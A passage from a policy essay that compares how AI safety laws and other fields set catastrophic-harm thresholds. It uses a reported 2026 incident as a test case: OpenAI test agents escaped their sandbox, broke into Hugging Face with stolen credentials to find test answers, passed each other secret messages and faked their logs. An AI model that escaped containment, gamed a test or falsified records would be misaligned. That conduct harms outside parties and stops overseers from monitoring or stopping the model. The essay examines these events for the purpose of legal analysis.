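| People use a model to run 50,000 separate scams | No report | No report | Unclear |

### Running the Hugging Face break-in through the rules

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models began as a test of their hacking skill, for which the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents were confined to a network whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet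 access, and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods.

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to an OpenAI test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Nobody was injured, so under SB 53 the attack could be reportable only as deception.

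SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke it, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking in a closed environment, and for that reason Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably fell outside the exclusion.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the evaluator METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is a clear way to deceive a developer that relies on logs for monitoring. The state official had said on August 10, before METR's report, that the break-in fell short of the reporting threshold.

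The remaining condition is that the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be the hardest to meet. The faked logs make it easier to meet, because an agent that hides its actions is harder to stop before it does serious damage. By September, there was a reasonable case that OpenAI should have filed a report, but it isn't conclusive, because "materially increased" has no agreed measure and a model that is better at hacking doesn't automatically make mass casualties more likely.

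A spokesperson for California's emergency office took a narrower view, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but this event was much more unusual than an ordinary data breach. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

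Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the shutdown requirement he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

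OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the break-in to the public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days and that none of the incidents triggered SB 53.

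OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements. Under these rules, developers could detect an escape earlier than under a duty to report one afterward. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks the rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

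The RAISE Act, which isn't in force yet, would have led to the same result as SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It might have had to report well before the attack on Hugging Face, because Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May.

The outcome under EU law is less certain. The AI Act generally exempts testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. That exemption could cover the unreleased model in OpenAI's test, but not the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU. The stolen access might also have to count as one of the harms the Act lists. If the five datasets contained personal information, the best argument would be that the access breached data protection rights.

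### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November without having to show that the Hugging Face break-in was a catastrophe. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strong safeguards while testing dangerous models without them. He also argues that the company's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The nuisance claim can therefore rely partly on harm that hasn't happened.

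The state could in principle use SB 53 in a case like this, because a breach of another law can also be grounds for a suit under the Unfair Competition Law (*California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*). But *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Xinhua, Boone and Smalley, 2026) describes claims about deception and unsafe testing, and none mentions a missed SB 53 report. Such a claim would have been awkward after another state office had said that no report was due.

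SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which resembles Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public. He can challenge more statements under the Unfair Competition Law, because he doesn't have to connect each one to possible harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A false promise to keep test agents away from the internet could be deceptive even if the worst likely result was a stolen dataset.

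The drawback is a much smaller fine. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. By comparison, SB 53 allows up to $1 million for one violation by a large developer, according to O'Melveny. The other remedies in Bonta's suit could matter more than the fine. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it improperly obtained and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

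OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

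This defense has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had breakouts too, and punishing the company that discloses most could lead the others to disclose less. But Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Smalley reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. A state with broader reporting rules might have received details of all of the incidents without going to court.

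Other states have also turned to general powers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand for information about the break-in. Boone notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot harms children and gives dangerous advice. These suits concern harm to individuals, which a 50-person severity cutoff would mostly exclude.

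### When greater harm means less liability

A cutoff can also protect companies from the largest claims. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have shielded a developer from liability when its frontier model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so it would have covered harm caused by ordinary carelessness.

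Suppose a careless developer releases a model that seriously injures 99 hospital patients, and a court awards each of them $1 million, for a total of $99 million. If the model seriously injures one more patient, the harm qualifies for the liability shield and the developer may owe nothing. Developers would therefore have less financial reason to prevent the largest disasters than somewhat smaller ones.

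OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it focused on serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and that it would help replace differing state rules with consistent standards. There is also an economic case for capping what a developer pays. No company could pay for a $500 billion disaster, and the threat of liability beyond a company's total wealth adds little to its incentives. But this doesn't explain why a developer should pay nothing for $1 billion in harm, which OpenAI could afford more easily than the victims could.

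Anthropic opposed SB 3444, arguing that a transparency law should not excuse developers from accountability, and supported a rival bill that called for safety plans and outside audits. The frontier AI law Illinois later enacted, SB 315, follows California's disclosure rules.

The FRONTIER Act bill would similarly shield auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. If a catastrophic risk then materialized in a model the organization had assessed, victims could sue the organization only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence.

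The grid model's attack on the region causes a blackout with $2 billion in property damage and 80 casualties. If an auditor had carelessly approved the model's safeguards, owners of burst pipes and burnt-out transformers could not sue the auditor, and injured people could sue only if they could show willful misconduct. The city attack causes $900 million in damage and few injuries, so it isn't catastrophic. The shield would not apply, and the auditor's liability would depend on ordinary state law.

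The sponsors may have included this protection because one lawsuit after a catastrophe could ruin a small auditing firm, and few firms would accept that risk. A careless auditor could still lose its license, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. Revoking a license protects future customers but does not compensate the people whose homes flooded. Unlike SB 3444, the bill does not change victims' claims against the developer.

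### Power to stop a model

The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A temporary order could last up to 45 days. After a hearing, or if the developer didn't request one in time, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if the risk continued. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

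"Imminent" may be less demanding than it sounds. The bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm. Read literally, a risk can meet this definition even if no disaster is close. A model that could help someone release a pathogen might qualify before anyone had planned to do so. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, since Congress would presumably have added the word for a reason.

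The Secretary could have issued an emergency order despite the small loss at Hugging Face, because the decision would have depended on what could happen next. If officials had concluded that further OpenAI tests with the safety filters off could lead to an attack on a hospital network, they could have restricted only those tests. But they would have needed evidence that the possible harm exceeded 50 people or $1 billion, and a break-in that exposed five datasets doesn't provide that by itself.

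The Secretary could not use this power over a model just because it was very useful to scammers, even if the separate losses added up to billions of dollars a year. The developer might not have to report the scams either. By contrast, a loss of control with no victims could lead to a report and then to an extra outside assessment, which the bill lets officials demand after a critical safety incident. That assessment would still be about catastrophic risk, so it would not have to cover whether the model also made fraud cheaper.

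The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill wouldn't limit federal action on other grounds. An agency that already had power over fraud could still use it against a developer without the hearing or time limits the bill requires, but the bill would give the agency no new power.

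### What the states could still regulate

The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to catastrophic risk, and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers existing state laws, although the bill says states may not "adopt or enforce" rules imposing such obligations, and its sponsors want one national standard.

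States could keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those in Bonta's suit. They could also regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. But a state couldn't use the exception for rules on use to impose obligations on how developers build, train, test or release a model. For example, it could punish a company that used cloned voices to cheat customers, but it couldn't rely on this exception to make the model's developer test for voice fraud before release.

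A state might still be able to require that test, because the bill's limits on state disclosure and audit rules apply only to catastrophic risk. Most fraud falls below that cutoff, where states would keep more power. A law that made developers publish how often their models helped with scams would arguably fall outside all three prohibited areas, so California could pass it even though it could no longer write its own rules on pandemics.

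The bill's description of incident reporting, by contrast, begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and doesn't require the incident to be catastrophic or the model to be a frontier model. If a court considered scams to be safety or security incidents, the bill might block a state from requiring developers to report every scam network they ban. The federal government wouldn't receive those reports either.

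The same gap could affect escapes by smaller models. Suppose a model trained with half the computing power that the bill's coverage threshold requires breaks out of a test and shuts off a town's water. Its developer would have no federal duty to report the incident, because the model is too small to count as a frontier model. A new state law requiring a report would probably be invalid, because it would impose an obligation on an AI developer about a safety incident. The town could still sue if it could find out whose model caused the shutoff.

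## How other fields draw such lines, and what designs could replace a single cutoff

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also uses a figure of 50 people for major disasters, but combines it with a probability. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year.

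California's SB 53 uses a similar number but does not specify a frequency. There is no sign that legislators took their figure from HSE, and theirs includes serious injuries as well as deaths, while HSE's covers only deaths.

### Fifty deaths and one in 5,000

HSE's figure is one point on a graph of frequency against deaths, usually called an F-N curve. To draw the curve for a chemical plant, analysts list the possible accidents and estimate how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. Then, for each number of deaths N, they add up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people.

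Suppose an invented plant has three possible accidents. A fire would kill 5 people and has a 1 in 400 chance per year. An explosion would kill 60 (1 in 10,000), and a toxic cloud would kill 200 (1 in 50,000). Only the explosion and the cloud would kill at least 50 people, so the frequency at N = 50 is:

1/10,000 + 1/50,000 = 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300 a year.

That is within HSE's limit. To get limits for other numbers of deaths, HSE staff drew a straight line through the 50-death point, as they explain in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn. The line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, which means that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare:

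highest tolerable frequency of N or more deaths = 0.01 ÷ N per year.

The limit is therefore 1 in 10,000 for 100 or more deaths and 1 in 500 for 5 or more. The invented plant exceeds the limit for 5 or more deaths because its three accidents have a combined frequency of about 1 in 380. An analyst who looked only at accidents with 50 or more deaths would have missed the fire, which accounts for more expected deaths than the other two accidents combined.

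On a line with this slope, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people contribute about as many expected deaths as those that kill between 100 and 1,000. A steeper line would be stricter about the largest accidents. HSE noted that recent research had questioned building such extra weight for large accidents into the mathematics, and told inspectors to use expected deaths instead. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* also quotes legal guidance that decisions about safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

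HSE can explain where its limit came from, unlike California's legislators. It examined the risk that industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed its reports, and after improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. But HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model that millions of people use differs from a chemical plant at least as much as a dam or stadium does, so the criterion may not suit it either.

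Companies whose risks are within HSE's limit must still follow established good practice, whatever the estimated risk, and add further safety measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2008, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million. The inspectors' guidance mentions a suggested maximum ratio of 10 between cost and benefit, so a plant close to the limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million for each death it could expect to prevent. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can omit harms just below the cutoff from its framework.

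The grid model from the earlier example had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a blackout with 80 casualties. If at least 50 of those people died, the risk would be five times HSE's limit. But nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is right. A chemical company can estimate accident frequencies from decades of records on leaking valves and failed pumps, while an AI developer has very little data on how often agents attack power grids.

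### British scales with several steps

Some British authorities grade disasters on a scale instead of using a single cutoff for catastrophe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one from the National Protective Security Authority, which advises organizations on security threats. A single incident is "severe" on that scale if it causes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic harm.

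That paper used the scale for its own definition of severe harm, and in one place it kept the scale's upper limit of 1,000 deaths. Read literally, this would mean that an incident with 5,000 deaths is not severe. That is obviously not the intended meaning, and elsewhere the definition is "greater than 100". A step on a scale needs an upper limit to separate it from the next step, but a cutoff has only a lower limit.

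The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), a public list of the most serious risks to the country, shows how the lower steps of such a scale work.

| Step | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
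| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(Some of the casualty ranges overlap slightly in the original.)

Much of what SB 53 calls catastrophic would be only moderate on this scale. Fifty-one deaths fall in step 3, and so does $1 billion, which is about £760 million. If the 51 people were injured but survived, the harm would fall in step 2. The lowest readings of OpenAI's cutoff, 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, both fall in step 5. The British government designed the scale for an economy much smaller than that of the United States, so an American version would presumably place $1 billion even lower.

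The government scores seven kinds of impact. Besides deaths and money, these include disruption to essential services, environmental damage and changes in people's behavior. In 2023 it combined the scores into one. According to its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the most severe consequences drive the overall score. ProtectUK, a British counterterrorism advice service, similarly tells organizations to use the highest of their seven ratings. Either method would grade an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million in property, even though it falls just short of both of SB 53's thresholds.

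Grades still depend heavily on the scenario. In the 2026 register, the government raised its rating for a general failure of the water supply to catastrophic, because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, it rated a cyberattack on water infrastructure only moderate, even though recovery could take several months. Britain's grade for an AI attack on the water supply would therefore depend on which of these scenarios the attack resembled.

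The register also leaves out harms that build up gradually, because it covers only "acute" risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. The UK Government removed organized crime from it in 2023 as a "chronic" risk, although it put the cost at £37 billion a year or more. A single event that expensive would be catastrophic. A graded scale can therefore miss fraud just as SB 53's single-incident rule can, but the government now at least assesses chronic risks, including the changing effects of AI, in a separate analysis.

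The US government also uses a $1 billion line to count natural disasters. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, cites official figures showing 14 disasters above that line in 2018 and 27 in 2024, or about one every two weeks. These figures include all economic damage, so they aren't directly comparable with SB 53's property damage. Still, a $1 billion disaster seems to be a fairly ordinary event for the American government, though it would be unprecedented for an AI developer.

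### The implied price of a casualty

A cutoff with one figure for casualties and another for monetary losses implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53's rate is $20 million per casualty, and the rates in other texts are quite different.

| Text | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI's 2025 framework | 100 killed | $1 billion | $10 million |
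| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, lowest reading | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| UK register, start of "significant" | 201 killed | £1 billion | £5 million |
| UK register, start of "catastrophic" | 1,001 killed | £10 billion | £10 million |

The British rate doubles between these two steps because each step has roughly five times as many deaths as the one below it but ten times the cost. The doubling may be an accident of using round numbers, which is a reason not to read too much philosophy into any of these rates.

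The U.S. Department of Transportation uses an official "value of a statistical life," which was $13.7 million for 2024, to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. The figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million. The department values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million, so 50 such injuries are equivalent to $72 million. By the department's values, then, SB 53's threshold for deaths is lower than its $1 billion threshold for property damage, and its threshold for serious injuries is much lower still.

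OpenAI's figures are further apart. Two thousand deaths are equivalent to $27.4 billion, about a seventh of $200 billion. At California's rate of $20 million per person, OpenAI's cutoff of 2,000 people would correspond to $40 billion in damage. That is still four times the estimated cost of NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack discussed earlier.

California's legislators wrote two separate tests joined by "or" and never had to trade one against the other, so the thresholds don't show that they think a life is worth $20 million. The casualty test also mixes deaths and injuries, so it doesn't imply a single value per life. Legislators may have good reasons to treat harm to people more strictly than a cost-benefit analysis would, since insurance can replace a warehouse but not a person. Official values of a life also vary a lot between countries and over time, as HSE's £1.65 million shows.

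The comparison does show an inconsistency between the AI cutoffs. OpenAI's cutoff is higher than California's for both money and people, but the ratio between them is five times as large for money. OpenAI doesn't explain this difference in its published reasoning.

### Manipulation just below a line

Any cutoff with consequences gives people a reason to stay on the right side of it. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied an example in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In 2004, China's government began giving each province yearly "death ceilings" for several categories of accident. If a province exceeded a ceiling, its officials were less likely to be promoted.

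Fisman and Wang compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceiling. In every category, far fewer provinces were just above their ceilings than just below. Safer workplaces and roads alone should not have produced such a sharp break, because accidents involve too much luck for anyone to hit a target precisely. The most likely explanation is that some officials manipulated the count, for example by leaving out the last few deaths of the year.

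The ceilings may also have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives, which is some evidence that the targets worked better when the people closest to the accidents had a reason to care about them. But the same incentives gave city officials a reason to underreport deaths, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was real.

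The ceilings for Chinese officials applied to yearly totals, while SB 53's cutoff for AI developers applies to a single incident, and no AI incident has come close to it so far. Under SB 53, the penalty is also weaker, because a developer whose model causes a catastrophe mainly has to file a report, while an official who exceeded the ceiling could lose a promotion. Hospitals and insurers, rather than the developer, would count most of the deaths and price most of the damage.

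Forecasts are easier to manipulate than body counts. Before release, the developer chooses the assumptions behind its blackout scenario. A small change in them could lower the forecast from 55 casualties to 45, and nobody outside the company could show that the change was dishonest. No published evidence shows that a developer has done this. Still, the Chinese study is a good reason to have outsiders check the assumptions, especially if legislators attach heavier penalties to the cutoff.

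A cutoff can also give developers a reason to exaggerate harm. The liability shield in Illinois's failed bill SB 3444 would have done so for a careless developer that caused a harm just short of 100 casualties.

### Two test cases

Two invented cases, a fraud and a power outage, make the alternatives to a single cutoff easier to compare. In the fraud, an unsupervised AI agent spends six months deceiving 7,500 people, who send it an average of $40,000 each, or $300 million in total. In the outage, an unsupervised agent cuts off a city's electricity for a week. Twelve people die and 25 are seriously injured. The outage costs $700 million, of which $100 million is property damage and the rest is lost business and emergency supplies.

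| Design | $300 million fraud | Week-long city outage |
|---|---|---|
| High cutoff, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Far below | Far below |
| Lower cutoff, as in SB 53 | Below, even if it counts as one incident | Below on both casualties and property |
| Graded steps, as in the UK register | Moderate as one event, left out as organized crime | Moderate |
| Expected harm | Depends on probability, likely to rank high | Depends on probability |
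| Description, as in the EU's rules on serious incidents | Unclear | Included, because people died |

### The case for a high cutoff

OpenAI argues for a high cutoff mostly because a developer has a limited number of people who can test for dangerous abilities. Fraud teams will always have more incidents to show for their work than a team that studies pandemics, and a high cutoff protects the pandemic team's time. Police forces, banks and consumer protection agencies already deal with fraud and local outages, but no institution besides the developer is well placed to test whether an unreleased model can help design a pathogen.

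A high cutoff also makes duties clearer and leads to fewer arguments about particular events. NotPetya's cost, for example, falls so far short of $200 billion that nobody needs to work out how much of it was lost business. Anterola and colleagues give a similar reason for triggering safeguards at any success rate clearly above zero on a simulated attack. They write that a binary line is "harder to dispute" than a chosen rate such as 5%.

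But disputes about forecasts remain under a high cutoff, and probably get worse. No AI incident has killed thousands of people, so developers can't check their predictions against experience. Two experts who agree that a model could black out one city may disagree by a factor of 100 about its chance of blacking out half a continent.

In the two test cases, the fraud reaches 0.15% of $200 billion and the outage 0.35%. OpenAI would probably still test for the hacking skills behind the outage, because someone could use them in a much larger attack, but it would have no such reason to test for the skills behind the fraud.

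### The case for a lower cutoff

California, New York and Illinois have chosen a lower cutoff than OpenAI's, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed the same one for the whole country. It includes disasters that most people would call catastrophic but OpenAI's cutoff excludes, such as a nerve agent release that kills 400 people. It is also closer to events that have happened, which makes forecasts easier to check. Because these laws mostly require disclosure, including a few too many harms would burden developers relatively little.

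Both test cases fall below this cutoff too. If legislators lowered the figure again, to $250 million, the fraud would be large enough, but six months of separate deceptions would probably not count as one incident. The outage would still fall short, because only $100 million of its cost was property damage. To include both cases, legislators would also have to change which losses they count and how they add them up. They could include lost business and restore the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

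A lower cutoff would also cover more ordinary accidents with a slight connection to AI. A developer that had to write about every outage costing $50 million might produce a long document with only two pages on the pandemic scenario.

### The case for graded steps

A graded scale makes mistakes near a boundary matter less. If an analyst rates an outage "limited" when it should be "moderate", it still appears in the assessment, whereas the same mistake under a single cutoff can remove it completely. A graded scale has more boundaries to argue over, but each one affects the result less, so analysts should also be less tempted to adjust a number to change the rating. The Cyber Monitoring Centre uses such a scale for attacks that have already happened.

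In 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed "a graduated family of floors" for hacking ability rather than for harm. The lowest floor is completing a simulated attack on a company network, the middle one is finding security flaws without human help, and the highest is breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. They wrote in July that automated systems had already reached the middle floor for open-source software, where one had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Since then, OpenAI's Astra models have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network on every completed run, which looks very much like the highest floor.

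A single cutoff would have triggered at the lowest level and given no further signal as models improved. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently enforce shared levels. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard that other companies follow.

Grades also impose no duties by themselves. The British government uses its register to compare risks and plan for emergencies, and a "moderate" rating doesn't oblige a company to do anything. Legislators who wanted a graded AI law would have to attach a duty to each grade. They might require a developer to summarize moderate harms once a year, report significant ones within 15 days and get an outside review before releasing a model that could cause a catastrophic one. Under such a law, the developer would have to include the city outage in its yearly summary. It would have to include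 the fraud only if the law treated a six-month campaign as one event.

### The case for expected harm

A regulator could also do without a cutoff and compare risks by expected harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that thresholds on misuse be based on expected harm. HSE applies the same principle when it advises inspectors to compare sites by expected deaths. The great advantage of this approach is that it counts harms that a cutoff would exclude for being $1 too small.

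Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would add a 50% yearly chance of the fraud, a 2% chance of the outage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster. The deaths and injuries in the outage add about $200 million to its cost at the Department of Transportation's values, bringing the total to $900 million.

| Harm | Calculation | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.5 × $300 million | $150 million |
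| City outage | 0.02 × $900 million | $18 million |
| $200 billion disaster | 0.0001 × $200 billion | $20 million |

Fraud has by far the highest expected harm, even though it is the smallest of the three. A developer that followed this table would put most of its effort into preventing scams. But the chance of the $200 billion disaster is the number it knows least about. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $200 million and the disaster would rank first. So the ranking depends on a guess, and fraud could get undeserved priority over harms that nobody can measure because the data on it is good.

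The method also requires value judgments that can be mistaken for technical choices. Some economists would count much of the $300 million as a transfer from victims to thieves rather than a loss to society, but the victims would still want action. A simple sum also ignores that a country may find it harder to recover from one $200 billion disaster than from hundreds of frauds.

Supporters of the approach accept some of these limits. Anterola and colleagues follow Koessler and colleagues in using expected harm to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and in leaving the decision to release a model to a broader review. Rough numbers may be good enough for this role, which is more modest than replacing the cutoff.

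### The case for descriptions

Lawmakers can also describe the harms that matter without giving numbers. The EU's 2024 definition of a serious incident takes this approach, as does Representative Latta's 2026 amendment on AI attacks that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers left their threshold for severe harm unspecified because they thought society should set it.

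A description can include harms that are hard to count, such as canceled operations or a city's loss of trust in its water supply. It also gives companies no number to aim just below. Although HSE uses a figure of 50 deaths, it also relies on descriptions. It writes that laws, official guidance and good practice often make clear what is acceptable, so regulators don't need explicit boundaries in those cases. It calls its numbers "guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense".

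That works for HSE partly because engineers have run chemical plants for generations and know what good practice looks like. Developers agree far less about how to contain an AI agent, so a company has a lot of freedom to interpret a word like "serious" in its own favor. The DeepMind reviewers ran into this problem and concluded that, without a consensus in society, the developer must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

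The EU's description clearly covers the city outage but may not cover the fraud. Lawmakers could fix this by naming fraud, as Meta did in its 2025 framework, though they would still have to describe how large a fraud must be.
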